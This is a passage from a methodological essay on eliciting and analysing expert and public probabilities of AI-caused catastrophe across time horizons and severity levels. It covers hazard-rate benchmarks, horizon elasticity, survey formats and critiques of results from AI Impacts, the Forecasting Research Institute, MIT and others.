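A respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance within 20 years and a 6% chance within 100 would not appear in a count of flat answers or reversals, because her estimate rose. But it rose by only one percentage point for a horizon five times as long. To judge how small that rise is, a researcher needs to compare it with the rise expected under some simple assumption about the danger.

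### The constant-hazard benchmark

The simplest assumption is that the danger is the same every year. The hazard rate, written λ, is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ never changes, the probability of the event within T years is:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here exp(−λT) is the chance of getting through all T years safely.

If a respondent says 5% within 100 years, the implied chance that the event does not happen in that time is 0.95, so λ = −ln(0.95)/100, or about 0.0005 (one chance in 1,950 each year). The same λ gives 0.5% within 10 years, 1.0% within 20, 2.5% within 50 and 9.75% within 200.

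If the hazard rate is constant, small probabilities grow almost in proportion to the horizon, but large ones grow more slowly because they can't exceed 100%. For example, someone who says 40% within 20 years would have to say 92% within 100 years.

### Horizon elasticity

Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − P) = λT. The left side is the cumulative hazard, meaning all the yearly hazard rates up to that date added together. At a constant rate, it doubles whenever the horizon doubles. The horizon elasticity compares how fast a respondent's cumulative hazard grows with how fast the horizon does:

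Horizon elasticity = ln[ln(1 − P2) / ln(1 − P1)] / ln(T2 / T1)

P1 is her answer for the shorter horizon, T1, and P2 is her answer for the longer horizon, T2. For small probabilities, the formula gives nearly the same result as the slope of her log answers against the log horizon. For large probabilities, that slope is too low. The dam with a 1% chance of failing each year has a constant hazard, and the formula gives it an elasticity of 1 between 10 and 100 years. The slope of the logs is only 0.82, because the probability of failure reaches 63% by year 100 and cannot exceed 100%.

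For the respondent who says 5% and 6%, the ratio ln(0.94)/ln(0.95) is 1.206. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.188 and that of 100/20 is 1.609, so her elasticity is 0.188/1.609, or about 0.12.

Her answers also imply a hazard rate for each period. The cumulative hazard is 0.0513 over the first 20 years, or 0.26% a year. It reaches 0.0619 by year 100, so the last 80 years add only 0.0106, or 0.013% a year. The implied yearly hazard is therefore about 19 times lower after year 20 than before it.

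| Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Horizon elasticity | Yearly hazard after year 20, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.4 | 13 times higher |
| 1% | 5% | 1.0 | about the same |
| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | 4 times lower |
| 5% | 6% | 0.12 | 19 times lower |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | zero |
| 8% | 5% | −0.30 | negative, which is impossible |

The near-flat case is less precise than it looks if she rounds to whole percentages. Her real estimates could be 4.5% and 6.5%, which gives an elasticity of 0.23 and a ninefold drop in the hazard, or both could be about 5.5%, which gives an elasticity of 0 and no later hazard. The elasticity is far below 1 in every case.

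The formula doesn't work for answers of 0% or 100%, which have no usable logarithm, or for questions without a time limit. It therefore can't be used to compare the 100-year version of the AI Impacts extinction question with the general version, which has no time limit.

#### A yardstick, not a norm

The constant-hazard benchmark is useful for comparison, but respondents can have good reasons to think that the danger from AI varies from year to year. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are still decades away should have an elasticity well above 1, as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament apparently did (their median answers for extinction by 2030 and 2100 give about 2.2). Someone who expects the danger to pass soon after such systems arrive should have an elasticity well below 1.

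#### Telling the respondent what she has claimed

The software can show the respondent who says 5% and 6% what her numbers imply, for example:

*If AI has not caused human extinction after 20 years, your answers give it about a 1% chance of doing so in the following 80. That makes the danger in each of those years about 19 times lower than in each of the first 20. Is this what you think?*

She may accept this and explain that people will either have solved the control problem by then or be dead. Her near-flat answer is then a claim about the world that other people can dispute. If she rejects it, she has to change a number, and the software shouldn't tell her which. She could get a constant hazard by cutting her 20-year estimate to 1.2% or by raising her 100-year estimate to 23%. The resulting estimates differ by a factor of about four over both periods, so a reader of her original answers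 could not have known how dangerous she thinks either period is.

A message like this puts some pressure on people to revise their answers. To limit it, the survey can show the equivalent sentence to everyone, including respondents with an elasticity near 1, and record both the original and revised answers.

### Four ways to ask for a curve

A respondent's cumulative curve shows the probability she assigns to the event happening by each date. Researchers can ask for this curve in several ways, and the mistakes respondents can make depend on the method.

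| Format | Incoherent answers it allows | Incoherent answers it excludes | What a flat answer looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates: the probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | A lower probability for a later date | None | The same number for two dates |
| Fixed probabilities: the year by which the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | An earlier year for a higher probability | None | A very long gap between years, or "never" |
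| Two steps: whether it will happen, then when if it does | Dates in the wrong order, or after the cut-off | A probability by some date that exceeds the overall one | Every date falls early |
| Drawing the curve | None, if the line can only go up | Any fall over time | A level stretch of line |

#### Fixed dates

Asking about fixed dates makes flat answers easiest to see, because the respondent gives the same number for different dates. It also leaves part of the probability curve unmeasured. If someone gives 5% by 2100, the researcher doesn't know how the other 95% is split between "later" and "never".

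The choice between a calendar date and a number of years also matters when a survey is repeated. "By 2030" was more than eight years away for the tournament forecasters in 2022 and is about four years away now, so a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard should have halved her answer. "Within 10 years" keeps the horizon the same but moves the end date.

#### Fixed probabilities and "never"

Fixed-probability questions usually ask for the years by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. These levels suit a milestone that most people expect eventually, but not extinction. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extinction a 5% chance with no time limit, so they would have no year to enter for even 10%. Levels of 0.1%, 1% and 5% would work better.

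The respondent who says 5% within 20 years and 6% within 100 shows how a flat response to time horizon appears in this format. Suppose the survey asks when the cumulative probability reaches 1%, 5% and 10%, the hazard she assumes is constant within each period, and the lower rate continues after year 100. She would answer 4 years, 20 years and about 430 years. If she thinks the danger ends before then, her estimate never reaches 10%, and the form needs a way to record that.

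In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, mostly AI researchers and theorists, for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to do most human jobs (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never". The share ticking "never" was 1.2% at the 10% level, 4.1% at 50% and 16.5% at 90%.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean has to exclude them, because "never" is not a number, but a median can count them as later than any year. If the median also excluded the 28 "never" answers, the 90% date of 2075 comes from at most 142 people. Counting everyone would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, which would be later than 2075 unless the answers cluster at that year.

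People often choose "never" when a question explicitly offers it. Müller and Bostrom also reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference on AI, which asked when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

If a survey has no box for "never", respondents may make up a year to mean it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer for when there would be a 10% chance that all occupations could be automated was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 years, so at least one respondent must have entered an enormous number.

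#### Two-step questions

In a two-step question, the respondent first gives the probability that the event happens at all, or before some distant cut-off. She then assumes that it does happen and gives dates for it. The researcher multiplies the two to get the unconditional curve:

P(by date t) = P(ever) × P(by date t, if ever)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question of this kind from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median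 expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of about 20%, 40% and 60% for those years. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% around 2057 or 2058. One of the Institute's headings gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which drops the condition and puts the panel's median about seven years too early.

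This format makes it harder for a respondent to answer 5% for every horizon. To give 5% for both 20 and 100 years, she has to say that if AI causes extinction within 100 years, it will certainly do so in the first 20, which few people would say by accident.

Asking for probabilities across a range of dates can also hide insensitivity to the time horizon. Suppose a respondent would say 5% whether the cut-off was 2050 or 2100. Asked about dates up to 2100, she says 5% for 2100 and puts half of that probability before 2050. Her answers of 2.5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 make it look as if she has thought about time, but she would have said 5% for 2050 if that had been the cut-off. Giving different cut-offs to randomly chosen groups would reveal this.

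#### Drawing the curve

Respondents can also draw the curve on screen, or drag points on it, while the software stops it from falling. This prevents reversals and lets respondents see any flat stretches. Ordinary surveys don't show them the curve their numbers imply.

The drawback is that the screen's design influences people's answers. On an axis from 0% to 100%, a rise from 0.1% to 5% is barely visible, so an extinction question needs an axis that spaces out small probabilities. If the software starts with a smooth rising line, many people will barely change it, and they will appear to have views about the 2060s that they never formed.

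### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities give different answers

The AI Impacts survey randomly assigned each respondent one of these formats for all the timeline questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulated the raw answers from the 2023 round. These are the medians for high-level machine intelligence.

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed dates | Median answer |
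|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely | in 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% likely | in 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% likely | in 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers asked for a year put a 10% chance 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. Those asked for a probability put them 10 and 40 years away, twice as far. Grace and colleagues find the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers, with a 50% chance 17 years away when researchers gave a year and 34 years away when they gave a probability. Their published 50% date of 2047 combines the two formats, which separately give about 2040 and 2057.

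The horizon elasticity between the 10% and 50% points is about 1.4 in both formats, because doubling both dates leaves their ratio unchanged. At least for these medians, the format moved the whole curve without changing how steeply it rises. This is mildly encouraging for using elasticity to compare surveys, but discouraging for estimating the level of the probability.

The gap also appears for single jobs. For retail sales work, the median answer in the fixed-dates format was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of researchers put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. For the automation of all occupations, the raw gap was smaller where the formats can be compared. The median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years in the fixed-dates format and 40 years for a 10% chance in the fixed-probabilities format.

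In their preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. One likely cause of the gap is that asking when something becomes 90% likely assumes it will eventually happen. Another is that "within 10 years" sounds short, which leads people to give a low probability. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A survey could ask some researchers the question again in the other format at the end and count how many contradict themselves, for example by giving a 30% chance by 2043 and then naming 2043 as the date when the chance reaches 50%.

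*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, lists such effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys and for that reason urges caution about the dates they produce. The effect could be large for catastrophe estimates. If a change of format halved every date on a risk curve, 5% within 100 years would become 5% within 50, which at a constant hazard means 9.75% within 100. The effect may not carry over from milestones to catastrophes, but a researcher who compares risk figures from surveys in different formats should allow for a factor of two.

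#### Subjective experience in AI

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats with researchers and with the public. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems that can perceive and feel would exist. Each person answered in one format and also gave a probability that such systems will never exist.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
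|---|---|---|
| Probability that such systems exist now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts (p = .882). This does not necessarily contradict the AI Impacts result, because their test compares the middle of the curves, and answers in the two formats differ mostly at the far end. By 2100, researchers gave 70% in one format and 90% in the other. The public gave 60% by 2100 in one format and 90% by 2075 in the other.

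The missing "never" option explains at least some of this. The fixed-probability format required respondents to enter a year by which they thought the event was 90% likely to have happened. But at least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or more, so no year could match their beliefs. Dreksler and colleagues note that the lack of this option may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

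### From three points to a curve

Each respondent's three answers give only three points on a curve. Researchers have to estimate the rest of the curve to get a probability for any other date, to combine the two formats, or to compare survey rounds that asked about different calendar years.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points by minimizing the squared differences between the curve and the answers. It then averages everyone's curves at each date.

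Adamczewski objects to several steps. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't match three points exactly, so it can contradict what the respondent said. In those cases, minimizing squared error tends to fit two of the points well and the third badly, and the third is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave over 99.9%, which is 777 times the odds the respondent gave. Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

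He prefers to measure error with log loss, which penalizes a miss near 0% or 100% more than an equal miss near 50%. The choice would matter greatly for catastrophe estimates, where all the answers are near zero. Suppose the curve gives 1% for someone who said 0.1%, and 55% for someone who said 50%. The second miss is about 31 times worse than the first under squared error, but the first is slightly worse under log loss.

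Adamczewski also replaced the gamma distribution with his own curves, which pass through every point. He published the fitted curves but kept the formulas proprietary. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes his report as an improvement on the earlier analysis. Yet neither change of fit moved the combined forecast much, and he says he doesn't fully understand why so little of the error shows up there. His criticism therefore does little to change the headline dates for machine intelligence, but it gives more reason to doubt the individual curves, which a within-subject test depends on.

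The method of combining people's curves made a much bigger difference. The average of the curves for automating all occupations, taken at each date, reaches 80% only in 2843, because a minority of researchers gave low probabilities even to distant dates. Adamczewski takes the median at each date, which produces a more confident forecast, but has very low confidence that this method is better. Forecasts for later centuries also depend heavily on the gamma formula. Researchers in the fixed-dates format gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so their curves' values for 2500 are extrapolated using the formula.

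#### Curves through a near-flat answer

A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually. That is reasonable for a technology nearly everyone expects, but for extinction it would imply certainty in the very long run, even if a respondent's answer for this century was 5%. A curve fitted to catastrophe estimates needs to be able to level off below 100%.

Near-flat answers are especially sensitive to such assumptions. All three curves below pass through 5% at 20 years and 6% at 100.

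| Assumption | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard rate up to year 20, a lower one after | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| A constant elasticity of 0.12 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5% | 6% | 7.8% |
| A ceiling of 6%, approached at a steady rate | 0.5% | 2.2% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The respondent's two answers are equally consistent with a 0.3% and a 3.6% chance of extinction in the next year. She would surely reject 3.6%, because it would put well over half of the century's risk in the next twelve months. Asking her for the one-year figure would resolve the ambiguity. If a survey has room for only three dates, asking about 1, 20 and 100 years will reveal more about flatness than asking about 20, 50 and 100.

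### The 2026 panel's estimates by date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The experts' medians follow.

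| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The medians rise with the date in both scenarios, as they did in the 2022 tournament. The yardstick shows by how much. Counting from June 2026 to the end of each year named, they imply these yearly hazard rates:

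| AI progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario the hazard is almost constant until 2050, with an elasticity of 0.97, and then halves. In the slow scenario it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back. Both patterns make sense, because the danger can begin only once powerful systems exist, which happens by 2030 in the rapid scenario and later in the slow one. People who survive to 2050 may also have learned to manage the danger, which would help explain the later declines.

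In both scenarios, the median estimate for 2100 is exactly twice the one for 2050, although the horizon is three times as long. Many panellists may simply have doubled their previous number, and the medians can't show whether they did this or formed a considered view about the late century.

#### A smaller harm, in two steps

The same wave included a two-step question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

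| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% × 25% = 15.5% | 62% × 50% = 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 70% × 25% = 17.5% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 70% |

"50% by 2035" therefore describes the timing of an event that may not occur, and the median expert's actual probability for 2035 is closer to one in three. The experts' implied hazard stays between about 3% and 5% a year throughout, so their curve is close to the benchmark.

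Multiplying by 62% is correct only if panellists assumed, when they gave their dates, that the event happens before the end of 2050. If some of them assumed only that it happens eventually, their 50% should be multiplied by their probability that it ever happens, which would be higher than 62%.

Multiplying medians can mislead, as dividing them can, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three people.

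| | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2035, if it happens by 2050 | Product: chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, person 1 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Panel A, person 2 | 62% | 30% | 18.6% |
| Panel A, person 3 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| **Panel A, median** | **62%** | **50%** | **24%** |
| Panel B, person 1 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Panel B, person 2 | 62% | 90% | 55.8% |
| Panel B, person 3 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
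| **Panel B, median** | **62%** | **50%** | **47.5%** |

Both panels have medians of 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But the median of the panellists' own probabilities for 2035 is 24% in panel A and 47.5% in panel B. In panel B, the two people who think the event likely also expect it fairly soon. Real panels probably resemble panel B, since a person who expects AI to cause serious harm will often expect it early. If so, the 31% figure for experts may be somewhat too low.

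The same caution applies to the dates for general intelligence and to the yearly hazard rates, which also come from medians. The Institute can avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers and taking the median of the products.

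## Asking for probabilities at several levels of severity

Researchers can test the response to severity much as they test the response to time. They fix the horizon, say at the end of the century, and ask for the probability of harms of different sizes. A severity ladder is a series of these questions with rising thresholds, in which each outcome includes the next. It might ask about AI causing at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction.

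### Three formats for the same beliefs

Suppose a respondent gives AI a 10% chance of killing at least a million people by 2100, a 4% chance of killing at least a billion, and a 1% chance of killing everyone. A survey can collect these beliefs in three formats.

| Format | What the survey asks | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nested thresholds | How likely is it that AI kills at least a million people? At least a billion? Everyone? | 10%, 4%, 1% |
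| Exclusive categories | Divide 100% among: under a million deaths, a million to a billion, over a billion with survivors, everyone | 90%, 6%, 3%, 1% |
| Conditional | How likely are a million deaths? If a million die, how likely is it that a billion do? If a billion die, how likely is it that everyone does? | 10%, 40%, 25% |

Subtracting the probability of reaching one threshold from the probability of reaching the threshold below it gives the probability of the category between them. The chance of a death toll between a million and a billion is 10% − 4% = 6%. Adding up the category probabilities, starting with the most severe, recovers the threshold probabilities, since 1% + 3% = 4% and 4% + 6% = 10%. Each conditional probability is the probability of reaching one threshold divided by the probability of reaching the threshold below it. Here they are 4/10 = 0.4 and 1/4 = 0.25, and multiplying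 10% by both gives the 1% for extinction.

These conversions work for one person's answers and for a group's mean thresholds and mean categories. They can fail for medians, as they can with answers about dates.

A respondent who gives 5% for every rung looks different in each format.

| | Nested thresholds | Exclusive categories | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 5%, 5%, 5% | 95%, 0%, 0%, 5% | 5%, 100%, 100% |
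| Reversal | A higher number for a worse harm | Would need a negative number | Would need more than 100% |

A step ratio of 1 means that every catastrophe that reaches the lower severity level also reaches the higher one, so the outcomes in between have zero probability. A respondent can enter 5% at three severity levels without noticing that she has ruled out an AI disaster that kills two million people and then stops. She is much less likely to miss this if she has to enter 0% for disasters of that size, or 100% for the chance that a disaster killing a million people goes on to kill a billion.

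The two formats that make flat answers conspicuous can also make respondents seem sensitive to severity when they aren't. A respondent with no view on the categories may put 2% in every harmful one because leaving a box empty looks like an oversight. With three harmful categories, her answers imply a 6% chance of at least a million deaths. If the survey splits the same range into five, they imply 10%. In the conditional format, the easy answer is 50%. A respondent who starts at 10% and says 50% twice ends at 2.5% for extinction, but if the researcher adds two levels in between, she says 50% four times and ends at about 0.6%. A consistent respondent would give higher conditional probabilities for the shorter steps, and they would multiply to the same figure. Randomly assigning respondents to versions with different numbers of levels would reveal both habits.

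Respondents can also miss the "if" in a conditional question. If the respondent in the example typed 4% as her overall probability of a billion deaths, the researcher would multiply it by 10% and record 0.4%.

The forecasting website Metaculus has used the conditional format for AI. At one point its forecasters gave a 33% chance of a disaster this century that would cut the world's population by at least 10% within five years. They gave a 40% chance that such a disaster would be caused by AI, and a 50% chance that one caused by AI would cut the population by at least 95%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 13.2% for an AI catastrophe and 6.6% for one that cuts the population by at least 95%.

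The middle half of the answers to the last question ran from 15% to 87.5%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe and still differ almost sixfold on the chance of near-extinction. At least a quarter of the forecasters were close to the all-or-nothing view that an AI that can kill a tenth of humanity will go on to kill the rest. If the survey had used nested thresholds, the researcher would have had to work out this disagreement from ratios of small numbers.

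### The 2008 conference survey

Participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford received an informal survey with nested severity thresholds. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers for the period before 2100. The step ratios in the last two columns are calculated from those medians.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Million to billion | Billion to extinction |
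|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

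Superintelligent AI is the only cause with a step ratio of 1. If its row represented one person's beliefs, that person would assign zero probability to an AI killing more than a billion people but leaving survivors.

The other rows serve as a control, as the asteroid question does for time horizons. The same participants cut their estimate a hundredfold between a natural pandemic that kills a billion people and one that kills everyone. People who ignored severity would not have done that, so the lack of change in their AI estimates probably has something to do with AI.

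The pattern down the last two columns supports this. Going from a million deaths to a billion multiplied the toll by 1,000, while going from a billion to everyone multiplied it by less than seven in 2008. If only the size of the toll mattered, the second step should be more likely than the first. Participants rated it less likely for wars, pandemics and nuclear terrorism, presumably because some people would survive in remote places. They rated it more likely only for superintelligent AI and the two kinds of nanotechnology disaster, which they may have pictured as able to reach the survivors. This all-or-nothing view would justify the flat step.

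The evidence for this reading is still limited. Sandberg and Bostrom plot each answer as a dot but don't link the dots that belong to the same person, so we don't know how many participants gave AI the same figure twice. Equal medians at a round number such as 5% are weak evidence of equal answers. The medians also leave out blank answers, although Sandberg and Bostrom warn that some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. If a fifth of participants did that for extinction, the true median would be the 37.5th percentile of the recorded answers, which could be well below 5%.

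The step from catastrophe to extinction in the 2022 tournament resembles the last step in 2008, because the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people. For AI by 2100, the ratio of the median extinction estimate to the median catastrophe estimate was 0.25 among AI experts and 0.18 among superforecasters. For all causes together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, a ratio of 0.3, and the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%, a ratio of 0.11. Superforecasters therefore thought that an AI catastrophe was more likely than the average catastrophe to lead to extinction, but far from certain to.

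### Five levels of harm in the MIT study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used exclusive categories. They surveyed the MIT panel from September to November 2025 by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons in between. For each kind of AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for a business-as-usual scenario and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risk.

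| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale had eight more columns, for harms such as privacy breaches and damage to democracy. These are the results for the five risks the experts rated most severe under business as usual. Mean severity runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

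| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The mean severities of dangerous capabilities and false information are nearly identical, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe than they gave false information. An average over the severity levels is therefore a poor substitute for the probabilities at each level.

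Together, the two figures put limits on the step ratio from severe to catastrophic. Mean severity equals 1 plus the probabilities of at least minor, at least substantial, at least severe, and catastrophic harm. For dangerous capabilities, these four probabilities add up to 2.49, and subtracting the 0.215 for catastrophe leaves 2.275 for the other three. None of the three can exceed 1, so the probability of at least severe harm is at least 0.275. It is also the smallest of the three, so it is at most a third of 2.275, or 0.758. The step ratio therefore lies between 0.215/0.758 = 0.28 and 0.215/0.275 = 0.78. For false information, the same calculation gives 0.17 to 0.41. Both ranges are below 1, so on average the experts gave some probability to harm that is severe but not catastrophic.

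Saeri and colleagues read the spread of points over the middle and top of the scale as uncertainty about how large the harm will be, rather than about whether there will be any. But the average can be spread out even when no individual expert is uncertain. If half the experts put all their points on substantial harm and the other half put all theirs on catastrophic harm, the average would cover both levels. Saeri and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophic harm. To learn how many held an all-or-nothing view, a researcher would have to count the people who gave points to catastrophic harm and none to severe harm.

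The experts responded to the scenario. With the safety measures in place, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition more than halved. This is a within-subject result, since each expert rated both scenarios, and it is obvious that the one with safety measures is supposed to look better. The study used a single horizon, so it can't show whether the same experts would have given lower figures for one year or higher ones for twenty.

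### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the probability of two very different sizes of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity was 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress.

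Dividing the probabilities gives step ratios of 0.016 and 0.08. Neither is quite right, because the question about the smaller event assumed no particular speed of progress. If panellists expect progress between slow and rapid, the ratio for their unconditional beliefs should lie between the two. Even the higher ratio is far below 1, as it should be for a step from 50 deaths to more than 800 million.

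In their written reasons, some panellists said they expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a direct argument for a low step ratio, but someone who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to respond would reject it.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the larger size from any cause. This includes catastrophes caused by AI, so the two questions are nested by cause instead of by severity. The Institute divided each respondent's AI estimate by their all-cause estimate and took the median of these ratios. The median share of the risk attributed to AI was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

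In the rapid scenario, dividing the medians (10% for AI by 2100 and 15% for all causes) also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results. Individual ratios also reveal errors, because any ratio above 100% is a reversal. The Institute could calculate personal step ratios in the same way if it asked about the smaller harm event under the same two scenarios.

Some of the variation in these shares probably comes from how people understood "caused by AI". Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. A pandemic that starts naturally and spreads because an AI system misjudged it might count as an AI catastrophe to the first group but not to the second.

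### Wording that breaks the ladder

A step ratio is meaningful only if each severity level includes the next. Several common question wordings fail this condition or make the ratio hard to interpret.

#### Deaths or dollars

Thresholds joined by "or" stay nested as long as every event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. Metaculus has asked about AI malfunctions before 2032 that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and about ones that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. At one point the forecasts for these nested questions were 80% and 25%, which leaves 55% for disasters that meet only the lower threshold. But the higher threshold requires 10 times the deaths or 200 times the damage. The step ratio of 0.31 mixes a small step in deaths with a large one in damage, and depends on which kind of disaster forecasters had in mind.

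The way surveys pair deaths with financial losses can be arbitrary. The panel's smaller event pairs a loss of $100 billion with 50 deaths, while the MIT study's top category pairs the same loss with a million deaths. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would therefore count as a "harm event" for the panel and a "catastrophe" in the MIT study. Such cases matter because panellists most often expected the harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

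Exclusive categories must also be defined so that every outcome fits exactly one of them. On the MIT scale, an accident that kills 50 people and costs $5 billion is substantial in one column and severe in another, while a loss of $50 billion fits no category. After pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the bottom of the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because AI already causes more than $10 billion a year in damage in some areas. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion and acknowledge the gap. An expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has to round it up or down, and her choice affects the headline figure.

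They also concede that the columns may not match. For example, permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic, but they suggest its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. The 18% for concentration of power may therefore consist largely of political outcomes in which few people die, and it can't be placed on a scale based on death tolls.

#### One disaster or a running total

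The MIT question asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years, according to MIT FutureTech's chart of the results. Read literally, the levels aren't exclusive, since minor and severe harm can both occur within five years. An expert who is certain of minor harm and gives catastrophe a 10% chance would want to enter 100 points and 10 points, but she has only 100 to allocate. She has to guess that each level's points should reflect the chance that it is the worst level reached.

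She also has to decide whether to add up separate harms. One expert wrote that it would be very hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. One year of that cost falls between the severe and catastrophic levels, but five years add up to $100 billion, which is catastrophic. Another expert asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The 2008 survey handled the question of adding up harms better, because it specified the total killed for AI and wars, and the number killed in the single biggest event for pandemics.

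#### Disempowerment and "extremely bad"

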